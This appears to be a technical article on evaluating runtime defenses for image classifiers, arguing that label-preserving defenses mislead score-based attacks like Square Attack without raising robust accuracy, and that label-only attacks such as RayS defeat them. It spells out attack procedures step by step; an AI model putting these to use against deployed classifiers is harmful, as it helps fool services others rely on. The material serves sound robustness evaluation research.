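# Evaluating runtime defenses that keep the predicted label: model tolerance, clean accuracy and claims of adversarial robustness

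## Classifiers, adversarial examples and defenses that act at prediction time

An image classifier is a trained program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Some defenses change the classifier by training it differently. Runtime defenses leave the trained classifier unchanged and act only when it answers a query, by altering either the picture it receives or the confidence scores it returns. The strictest runtime defenses change the scores but never the label. The base model is the trained classifier without a runtime defense.

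### From pixels to a margin

A colour picture reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Researchers usually scale each number to run from 0 (off) to 1 (full brightness). The network computes one raw score per label from this list, and these raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

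$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of label $i$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, interpret $p_i$ as the probability that the input belongs to class $i$ and define the classifier's output as the label with the largest $p_i$, its top label.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "truck". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so the top label is "cat". The margin is the score of a reference label, here the correct one, minus the highest other score. It is 1.5 in logits, or 0.62 in probabilities. If somebody alters the picture so that the logits become 3.1, 3.3 and 0.6, the margin drops to −0.2 in logits (about −0.10 in probabilities) and the top label becomes "dog". Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the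 two versions of the margin always have the same sign, but they differ in size, which matters when comparing papers. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses logits, while *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities.

The margin depends on which label is used as the reference. Javeri and colleagues define it as the largest score minus the second largest, regardless of which labels have those scores. This margin is never negative, so an attacker can try to reduce it but can't tell from it alone whether the attack has succeeded. That requires a fixed reference label. An attacker who knows the correct label can use it. A defender usually doesn't know it, and Chen and colleagues have the defender assume that the model's prediction is correct. For the altered cat picture, the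 attacker therefore computes −0.2 for "cat" while the defender computes +0.2 for "dog", and the defender can't tell from that value that the model has already made a mistake.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the change, adversarial examples would be trivial, since anyone can turn a cat picture into a dog picture by pasting in a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give a compact definition: for a clean input $x_0$ and a classifier $f$, the input $x$ is an adversarial example if

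$$\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) \ne f(x_0).$$

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, instead compare $f(x)$ with the correct label and require every value of $x$ to stay between 0 and 1 so that $x$ is still an image. The two label conditions are equivalent for images that the model classifies correctly. Evaluations normally start from those images, because a misclassified image needs no attack. Both definitions describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label.

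The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the overall change. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets every value move by up to eight steps, and a mid-grey 128 could become anything from 120 to 136. A budget of 0.05 is a little under thirteen steps. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, call both figures typical and use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and 0.05 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

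A budget can be interpreted only when the norm is known. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues allow a Euclidean budget of 5 on ImageNet. An attacker could use all of it by changing 25 values from 0 to 1, or by changing each of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by about 0.013, which is about three steps out of 255.

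*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes a linear explanation for why such small changes work. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score shifts it by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is almost 1, enough to erase most of the invented cat's lead of 1.5. Random noise of the same size would largely cancel out. Real networks are not linear, and other researchers instead attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that models use and people don't perceive, but the linear account does explain why many tiny changes can add up. In an extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner made the network Inception v3 misclassify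 pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Norms are a convenient way to measure the size of a perturbation, but Carlini and Wagner themselves say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and attackers outside the laboratory may not use one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running an optimizer.

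### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to a model can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower the error. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the picture back within the perturbation budget after each one. NIST calls full access to the model white-box access and treats it mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

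Owners of deployed models usually reveal much less. A company that sells image classification over the web accepts a picture and returns an answer, but keeps the parameters on its servers. If the answer includes confidence scores, an attacker can use them to guide a score-based attack. If it contains only the label, the attacker has to use a label-only attack, also called a decision-based or hard-label attack. The attacker then usually starts from a heavily altered picture that the model already gets wrong, and shrinks the alteration while keeping the label wrong (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026, *Random Logit Scaling*).

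Label-only attacks take more queries than score-based attacks because labels carry less information than scores. Chen and colleagues put the difference at thousands of queries versus dozens. That probably overstates the gap for the better label-only methods. *Back in Black* (Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, cites one called SurFree that can succeed with 500 queries or fewer.

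In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model that resembles the target, uses full white-box access to the substitute to craft adversarial examples, and submits them to the target. This can work because models with different architectures and training data frequently misclassify the same adversarial examples. Some versions query the target to label training data for the substitute, while others build the attack without querying it.

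An attacker may or may not know that a defense is running, regardless of what the model returns. An attack designed with that knowledge is an adaptive attack.

### The score-based loop and Square Attack

A score-based attacker tries to drive the margin below zero by trial and error. Some estimate the gradient: they query the picture $x$, query it again after a small random change $\mu u$, and take

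$$\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

as a rough slope, where $f$ now stands for the margin. They usually average several such estimates before they move. Others skip the slope and search at random, keeping whatever helps. Fu and colleagues write the standard loop in a form that covers both:

1. Query the clean picture and record its label and margin.
2. Propose a changed picture that stays within the perturbation budget.
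3. Query the model with the proposal and compute the margin from the returned scores.
4. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the proposal as the new base for changes. Otherwise throw it away.
5. Stop with a success once the margin is below zero, or with a failure once the query budget runs out. Otherwise return to step 2.

The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may send per picture, often 10,000 in experiments. The number of queries matters because web services typically charge for them and some defenders look for runs of suspiciously similar queries.

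Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the usual example of random search, and most papers on runtime defenses test against it. Its maximum-norm version first divides the picture into vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifts each colour channel of each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Each later proposal alters one randomly placed square, adding $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to each colour channel across the whole square and clipping the result to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Each value in the square therefore ends up exactly $\epsilon$ above or below its original value, unless it hits pure black or full brightness, so the attack uses nearly all of the allowed change at every step. On a 224-by-224 picture, the squares start at 50 pixels a side and shrink on a fixed schedule to 3.

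Here is how a run on the cat picture might go. All the margins are invented; the clean picture has a margin of 1.5.

| Step | Change to the picture | Margin returned | Decision | Best margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stripes over the whole picture | 0.9 | Use as starting point | 0.9 |
| Iteration 1 | Square near the top left | 1.1 | Throw away | 0.9 |
| Iteration 2 | Square over the ear | 0.4 | Keep | 0.4 |
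| Iteration 3 | Square over the muzzle | −0.2 | Keep and stop | −0.2 |

Before the end, the attacker used the scores only to decide whether each proposal beat the best so far. A score-changing defense targets that comparison. If the system had returned 1.0 in iteration 2, the attacker would have discarded a useful square and searched elsewhere. But the finished picture, with the stripes and both squares, would still be within the budget, and the base model would still label it "dog".

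The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how it searches. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The attack took 401 queries on average when it scattered the changed pixels and chose their signs independently, but only 73 when it changed solid squares with one sign per colour channel. They attribute the difference to convolutional networks' small square filters, since a square patch completely fills more of them than any other shape of the same area. Starting from stripes instead of random noise cut the median from 26 queries to 11.

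Against undefended models the attack almost never fails. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, it failed on 0.3% of pictures for Inception v3 and on 0.0% for both ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, an older convolutional network. The median for VGG-16-BN was a single query, which means that for at least half of the successes the stripes alone were enough. Krone and colleagues ran it again in 2026 and included a vision transformer, a newer design that doesn't rely on stacked convolutional filters:

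| Model and data | Maximum-norm budget | Attack success rate | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100% | 67 | 147 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 99.6% | 31 | 221 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer), ImageNet | 0.05 | 99.9% | 102 | 204 |

The attack success rate is the share of pictures the model classified correctly before the attack but misclassifies after it. The query columns cover only successful attacks, so an attack that gives up on difficult pictures looks more efficient than it is. Some pictures also take far more queries than the averages suggest. On the hardest 5% of pictures for Inception v3, Square Attack needed 2,779 queries on average. A small query budget can therefore make even an undefended model look somewhat resistant.

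### Changing the model or changing its answers

Adversarial training tackles the problem in the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as one optimization nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is an attack that searches, for each training picture $x$ with correct label $y$, for the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the model's error $L$ as large as possible. The outer part then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on those altered pictures, and training alternates between the two. When this training works, it moves the boundary between labels so that crossing it takes a larger change. Krone and colleagues used their own score-based method at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to attack one such model, a large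 network near the top of a public robustness ranking. They succeeded on 18% of 100 pictures, against 100% for the ordinary ResNet-18. The sample is small, and the two networks differ in more than their training. But projected gradient descent with full access to the model also succeeded on only 18%, so the score-based method's limited access can't explain its failures.

Chen and colleagues report that adversarial training takes several times the computation of ordinary training and, on ImageNet, lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than ten percentage points. It also requires the training data and the right to modify the model, which someone running a purchased classifier may not have.

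Runtime defenses avoid the retraining, and Fu and colleagues divide the add-on kind by where it acts. Pre-processing changes the input before the model sees it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, for instance, add random noise to every query. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the true margin and $D$ the defense, the attacker observes $\mathcal{L}(D(x))$. The model is now classifying a slightly different picture, so its label may change, including on clean pictures from honest users. Post-processing lets the model finish and then changes the scores, so the attacker observes $D(\mathcal{L}(x))$. (A few runtime defenses fit neither description and add noise inside the network, or adapt the model while it runs.)

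Fu and colleagues present post-processing as leaving the label intact, which is true of their own design. But random noise on the logits can swap the top two labels when the margin is small, so the designer has to build label preservation in. In the cat example, a defense could return logits of 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5 in place of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, which shrinks the reported margin from 1.5 to 1.0 and leaves "cat" on top. It could do the same to the altered picture and leave "dog" on top. Chen and colleagues, who built their defense this way, acknowledge that post-processing does not improve the model's worst-case robustness.

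## What the model tolerates and what the defense claims

"This classifier is robust" can refer to three different measurements: how often the classifier survives random noise, how often it survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and how often one particular attack fails before its queries run out. An evaluator should work out which one a paper measured before comparing numbers. A defense that changes only the scores can raise the third by tens of percentage points but can't change the other two.

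### Three formulas

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the label that the whole system returns for the picture $x$, including any runtime defense, and $y$ is the correct label. Noise accuracy is the chance of a correct answer after random noise hits the picture:

$$N_\sigma = \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = y\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise changes every value independently, by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

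Tolerance is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures whose tolerance exceeds the perturbation budget:

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \ne y\}, \qquad R_\epsilon = \Pr\big[r(x) > \epsilon\big]$$

A picture the system already misclassifies has a tolerance of zero. Neither definition involves an attacker, queries or scores.

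Accuracy under attack does depend on an attacker. If the attack $a$ sends at most $Q$ queries and ends with a picture $a(x)$ inside the budget, then

$$A_{\epsilon,Q} = \Pr\big[f(a(x)) = y\big].$$

If a system always gives the same picture the same label, then $R_\epsilon \le A_{\epsilon,Q}$, because the attack's final picture is only one of the many that the budget allows. The gap can be large because the attack is poor or because a defense has misdirected it. An evaluator can't determine the size of the gap from $A_{\epsilon,Q}$ alone.

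### Why random noise is a weak test

A linear classifier has margin $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each of the $n$ input values. A perturbation of Euclidean norm $r$ lowers the margin most when it points directly against $w$, and the reduction is then $r\|w\|$. Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ per input value has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, but its effects on the margin largely cancel out, so $w \cdot \eta$ has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\|w\|$. To move the margin by a typical amount of $r\|w\|$, the noise must have $\sigma = r$ and therefore a norm of about $r\sqrt{n}$. A 224-by-224 colour picture has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so random noise must be about $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$ times as large as the worst perturbation to move the margin as far.

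Suppose the smallest perturbation that flips the label has a norm of 0.5. An attacker could spread it over the picture by changing each value by 0.0013, a third of one step out of 255. Random noise with the same typical effect on the margin has a norm of about 194. Ignoring the clipping that keeps the picture valid, this noise changes a typical value by 0.5, half the range from black to full brightness, so the picture would be mostly noise.

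The result is similar for the maximum norm. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$, with signs chosen to match the weights, lowers the margin by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, while random signs move it by only about $\epsilon\|w\|$. The ratio is again 388 if all the weights have the same size, and about 310 if they follow a normal distribution.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of random sign patterns an attacker would have to draw on a CIFAR-10 picture for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With a constant in the theorem set to 1, the bound is about 15 trillion. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives tens of millions, but 10,000 queries would be far too few either way. Real attacks use feedback to guide their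 search, and they don't need a close match. The paper cites a finding that the correct signs for the 20% to 30% of values with the largest gradients are enough for success rates above 70%.

### What noise accuracy does reveal

Noise is a weak attack, but its error rate still carries information about tolerance. For a linear classifier it fixes the tolerance exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the relation as

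$$r(x) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations ($-2.33$ for 1%). With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 picture the noise itself has a norm of 5.54, over 20 times as much. On a 224-by-224 picture the noise has a norm of 38.8 and the nearest error is still at 0.23.

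The formula also shows that an error-free result in noise is weak evidence of a large tolerance. A linear classifier that makes no mistakes on 1,000 noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ probably has an error rate below 0.3%, which implies a tolerance above about 0.27. Even an error rate of one in a million would imply a tolerance of just 0.48.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test picture, they estimated the noise level at which the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training and training on noisy pictures each raised both the noise level and the distance to the nearest error on average, though adversarial training raised the distance more and noise training raised the noise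 level more. They also apply a theorem that needs no assumption about the model: if a share $\mu$ (below one half) of a picture's noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This rules out a model that often fails in noise yet tolerates every small change to a noisy picture. It doesn't settle the question of adversarial examples, because the theorem covers the noisy copies and not the clean picture.

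Later attacks indirectly support the linear account. Mahmood and Rathbun describe GeoDA, a label-only attack from 2020 that treats the boundary near a picture as a plane. It finds a point on the boundary, adds random noise to it many times, and estimates the plane's orientation by checking which noisy copies get the wrong label. This wouldn't work well if the boundary were very uneven at that scale.

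A model's accuracy in noise is still not always a good guide to its tolerance. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, tolerated small perturbations better than an ordinary model but was no more accurate in noise. In another of their examples, about 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". On the linear account, the nearest poodle error would then be at a distance of about 0.25, and a targeted attack found one at 0.19. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

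I would use noise accuracy as a warning light, then, and not as a certificate.

Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defenses, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to hide gradients without adding tolerance. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A claim that a defense adds tolerance is suspect if the defense doesn't improve accuracy in noise, although the MNIST model shows that this suspicion can be wrong.

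### Keeping the label keeps every error

For a defense that preserves the label there is no need to estimate the change in tolerance, because a short proof settles it. Let $f$ be the base model and $g$ the defended system, and suppose the defense keeps the top label on every input, so that $g(x) = f(x)$ for all $x$. Then for any picture $x$ with correct label $y$,

$$\{\delta : g(x+\delta) \ne y\} = \{\delta : f(x+\delta) \ne y\}.$$

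The model makes mistakes on exactly the same perturbations with and without the defense. Tolerance is the smallest norm among these perturbations, so it stays the same, as does robust accuracy at every budget and in every norm. Noise accuracy is the chance that the noise is not one of these perturbations, so it doesn't change either. This holds however heavily the defense distorts the scores, and whether or not it does so at random. Accuracy under attack can change, because a score-based attack receives different scores and may end at a different image.

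The proof requires a defense to preserve the label on every input. A defense that does so only on clean pictures could enlarge or shrink the set, so its tolerance has to be measured again. Random Logit Scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, meets the condition exactly, because multiplying all the logits by one positive number doesn't change their order. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), by Chen and colleagues, comes very close. It changes the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model from 94.78% to 94.84%, a net difference of six pictures in 10,000.

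Fu and colleagues, who proposed Dashed Line Defense, ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet-50 classifies correctly, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per picture. Without a defense, the model kept the correct label on 1.6% of the pictures, so the attack produced 984 adversarial examples. Dashed Line Defense preserves the model's predicted label on every input, so the defended model also mislabels all 984. Its robust accuracy on this sample is therefore at most 1.6%, the same bound as for the undefended model.

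Fu and colleagues tried four versions of Square Attack on the defended model, and the lowest accuracy they report is 60.9%. For at least 593 of the 609 pictures that survived, there is an adversarial version within the budget that the defended model gets wrong, but the attacks didn't find it. By the same reasoning, robust accuracy is at most 3.1% for their RegNet-Y and 15.1% for their MaxViT-T, although the lowest defended accuracies they report are 66.3% and 81.4%.

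Fu and colleagues also state a stability bound on the scores. Suppose that no class score of the base model changes by $\epsilon$ or more between two pictures within a given distance of each other. Here $\epsilon$ limits the change in scores, not pixels. The defense can shift a score by up to $\tau$ on each picture, so the bound for the defended model loosens to $\epsilon + 2\tau$. With their setting of $\tau = 6$, the bound grows by 12, which is eight times the cat's lead of 1.5 logits in the invented example.

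They do prove a strong-sounding theorem in the other direction. Against a randomized version of the defense, an attacker who follows the standard loop succeeds with a probability of at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries. Here $\epsilon$ caps how far the true margin can move in one step, and $p$ is the chance that the defense reports a value from the branch that still rises and falls with the true margin. With $\tau = 6$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the bound is about 3%. But the theorem assumes a clean margin of at least $\tau$, and it covers only an attacker who keeps a proposal when the reported margin falls. It is a theorem about accuracy under one kind of attack, and an attacker who ignores the scores is outside it.

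The proof also affects comparisons with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues report that AAA keeps a CIFAR-10 model at 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack, while an adversarially trained model falls to 67.44%. The same attack reduces their undefended model to 0.09%, so the AAA model's robust accuracy can't be much above 0.1%. AAA scores higher than adversarial training because it misleads Square Attack, and the ranking may reverse against an attacker with another source of guidance.

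### What the authors concede

The designers of these defenses state most of the limits themselves, usually well after the abstract. Chen and colleagues concede that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness. They also write that it does not apply to transfer attacks or label-only attacks, because it hardly affects the decision boundary, and that it would raise a model's result on AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks for estimating robust accuracy, "in an undesirable manner". Attacks that follow the scores, or gradients computed from them, can fail when a defense distorts the scores, so an evaluator who runs AutoAttack without considering this would record a gain in tolerance that doesn't exist.

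Dashtbani and colleagues say that Random Logit Scaling "is not effective against decision-based attacks", and describe it as a defense mainly against score-based attackers. Fu and colleagues write that Dashed Line Defense "neither helps nor harms" in the label-only setting.

These statements are easy to test, even without the defense. A label-preserving defense gives a label-only attacker the same reply to every query as the base model would. Given the same random choices, the attack therefore sends the same sequence of queries and ends at the same image. Any published result for a label-only attack on an undefended model also holds for that model behind Random Logit Scaling or Dashed Line Defense.

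### RayS

A single label carries no hint of whether a failed attempt came close, so a label-only attack needs another measure of progress. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, use the distance to the decision boundary. They choose a direction $d$ that assigns each input value a plus or a minus sign, move all the values by the same amount $r$, and look for the direction in which the label changes soonest:

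$$\min_{d \in \{-1,+1\}^n} g(d), \qquad g(d) = \min\{r > 0 : f(x + r\,d) \ne y\}$$

Written this way, $r$ is the size of the perturbation in the maximum norm. Restricting the search to plus and minus signs loses little in practice, because gradient attacks under this norm also tend to end with most values at the limit. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a plus sign everywhere and no known distance.
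2. Flip the signs in one block of the picture.
3. Query the picture at the best distance so far, but in the new direction. If the label is still correct, drop the flip.
4. If the label is wrong, keep the flip and use a binary search to find the shorter distance at which the label changes.
5. After trying every block, cut the blocks in half and repeat. Stop with a success once the distance is within the perturbation budget.

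Step 3 saves most of the queries because rejecting a bad flip takes only one. This assumes that the label changes only once along each direction. In an invented run on the cat picture, brightening every value first produces "dog" at a distance of 0.30. The attacker switches the top half to darkening and queries at 0.30. The model returns "dog", so the attacker uses about eight more queries to find the new distance, 0.21. Next the attacker flips the bottom half, queries at 0.21, gets "cat" and drops the flip. The attacker continues until the distance reaches 0.05.

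Chen and Gu tested RayS on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per model, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.8% of the pictures for ResNet-50, with an average of 574 queries and a median of 296. For Inception v3 it succeeded on 98.9%, with an average of 748 and a median of 370. Dashtbani and colleagues used the same perturbation and query budgets on a pretrained ResNet-50, which allows a comparison:

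| Attack on ResNet-50 | Defense | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 74 |
| Square Attack | Random Logit Scaling | 48.5% to 59.6% | 14 to 188 |
| RayS | None, or Random Logit Scaling | 99.8% | 574 |

The ranges cover two settings of the defense. Chen and Gu ran RayS only on the undefended model, and the last row extends their result to the defended model by the argument above. Each paper used its own sample of images, so small differences are not meaningful, but the gap between 60% and 99.8% is large. An attacker who uses only the predicted label instead of the scores recovers nearly all of the attack success that the defense removed.

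The result depends heavily on the choice of label-only attack. On the same ResNet-50, three older methods succeeded on 14.2%, 19.9% and 36.0% of the images. These methods were designed mainly for the Euclidean norm and do badly under the maximum norm. A defender who tested only one of them could have reported, in good faith, that label-only attacks pose little threat.

### Label-only attacks as a check on other results

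RayS is also useful against models claimed to have real tolerance. Chen and Gu attacked five CIFAR-10 models trained with different methods, using a budget of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack and the average distance to the boundary that RayS found.

| Training method | Projected gradient descent, full access | Square Attack | RayS | Average distance |
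|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 0.040 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 58.2% | 42.5% | 0.029 |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 55.3% | 44.5% | 0.030 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 69.0% | 46.9% | 0.031 |

An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who sees only its labels, and this held for adversarial training and TRADES. For the other three models, the label-only attack RayS lowered accuracy 18 to 28 points further than projected gradient descent did, which is a sign of misleading scores or gradients. Adversarial interpolation had the best result under projected gradient descent, but its decision boundary is closer to the inputs than that of plain adversarial training.

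The average distance is the closest these papers come to measuring tolerance directly, but it is an upper estimate because a search can miss closer errors. On the adversarially trained model, SignOPT, an older label-only method, found errors at an average distance of 0.202, while RayS found them at 0.038.

Transfer attacks provide a further check because an attacker who works entirely on a substitute model doesn't use the target's scores. Chen and colleagues set these attacks aside as unrealistic because they need the target's training data or gradients, but not all of them do. Mahmood and Rathbun list DaST, a 2020 attack that trains the substitute without the original data.

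### Do label-only attacks cost too much?

Defenders usually reply that attacks using only the predicted label need far more queries than attacks using the model's scores. Dashtbani and colleagues give the same estimate as Chen and colleagues, thousands of queries versus dozens. On ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 0.05, RayS averages 574 queries and Square Attack averages 74, a factor of about eight. The RayS average is well within the 10,000 queries allowed in Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, which also assumes that the attacker knows about the defense.

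Most successful runs also fit within smaller budgets. If they take 574 queries on average, at most 23% of them can take more than 2,500, or the average would be higher. RayS therefore fools ResNet-50 on more than three quarters of the pictures within 2,500 queries, the limit in the Dashed Line Defense experiments. Fu and colleagues used other models, so this doesn't measure their defense, but it makes an accuracy of 60.9% against a competent label-only attacker look unlikely.

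Chen and colleagues support their reply with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They ran RamBo, a label-only attack, against their undefended model with 2,500 queries and several Euclidean perturbation budgets, and measured the model's accuracy under attack.

| Euclidean budget | RamBo, no defense | Square Attack, no defense | Square Attack, AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 18.8% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 94.1% | 0.3% | 82.4% |
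| 2.0 | 69.5% | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| 2.5 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 63.5% |

The argument that defending against score-based attacks is a reasonable target relies on the budget of 1.5, where RamBo achieves almost nothing. It fails at 2.5. AAA leaves nearly all labels unchanged, so RamBo should reduce the defended model's accuracy to about 10% as well, and the 63.5% under Square Attack is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. A budget of 2.5 is generous, at about eleven steps out of 255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. But the weak results at smaller budgets may be due as much to RamBo itself as to the lack of scores. RayS, which also uses only labels, succeeded on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures under the maximum norm at 0.031, with an average of 793 queries, although on a much smaller network.

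Label-only attacks have also improved since 2020. Liu and colleagues describe ADBA, which keeps the block structure of RayS but avoids most of the binary searches. It tests two flips at the current best distance and, if only one gives a wrong label, keeps that one after two queries. If both do, it shrinks the distance until one fails. Liu and colleagues' own method, DPAttack, adds a better starting direction, computed from the frequency content of the clean picture without any queries. It then tries to flip regions that belong together, because an equal split can put helpful and harmful changes in the same block and cancel the gain. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, particularly at low query budgets.

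Other groups have worked on the Euclidean norm and on mixed strategies. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to the search for a direction and reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses substitute models to suggest directions and reports outperforming 11 earlier methods. An evaluation from 2026 that relies on query counts from 2020 or 2022 probably overstates how many queries an attacker needs without the model's scores.

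Two other parts of the defenders' reply are weaker than the cost argument. Dashtbani and colleagues note that extra queries make an attack easier to detect, but Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defense that looks for suspicious series of queries, detected none of their attacks. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers don't need label-only methods because real services return confidence scores, but a defense that makes those scores misleading gives attackers a reason to use label-only methods.

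The number of queries an attack needs does matter when the query limit is tight. RayS needs a median of 296 queries on ResNet-50, so fewer than half of its attacks finish within 100, while Square Attack needs only 74 on average. A service that can enforce a limit of 100 queries per attacker therefore gains some protection by misleading score-based attacks. That protection is at most what it would get by returning no scores, because an attacker can always ignore them.

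### How to word the claim

For Dashed Line Defense on WideResNet-50, the published figures justify a claim like this:

With the defense, accuracy was at least 60.9% under each of four versions of Square Attack, measured on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the base model classifies correctly, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The defense keeps the base model's label on every input, so it does not change robust accuracy, which is at most 1.6% on these pictures. It does not protect against label-only or transfer attacks.

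The next version uses the same two numbers and overstates the result:

> Dashed Line Defense raises the adversarial robustness of WideResNet-50 from 1.6% to 60.9%, even against worst-case attacks.

The claim treats a failure of Square Attack as a property of the model, and "worst-case" here covers only the four versions that Fu and colleagues tried.

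## Why runtime defenses are expected to keep the predicted label

Runtime defenses are expected to keep the label on every input because this protects ordinary users, even though it leaves the model's tolerance unchanged. Ordinary users send most of the queries, and whenever a defense changes a correct label, one of them gets a wrong answer that the base model would not have given.

### What designers ask of a defense

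Qin and colleagues want a defense to keep clean accuracy, add little computation and plug into an existing model. They argue that the operator of a classifier rarely knows whether a query is normal or malicious, so the defense has to treat all queries alike. A defense that alters labels to confuse attackers would therefore also alter them for normal users.

Their own random-noise defense meets the accuracy condition only roughly, because adding noise to mislead attackers more often also makes the model err more often. Fu and colleagues tested it without an attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that WideResNet-50 classifies correctly. The noise made the model misclassify 26 of them at the weaker setting and 42 at the stronger one. AAA and Dashed Line Defense caused no errors on the same pictures.

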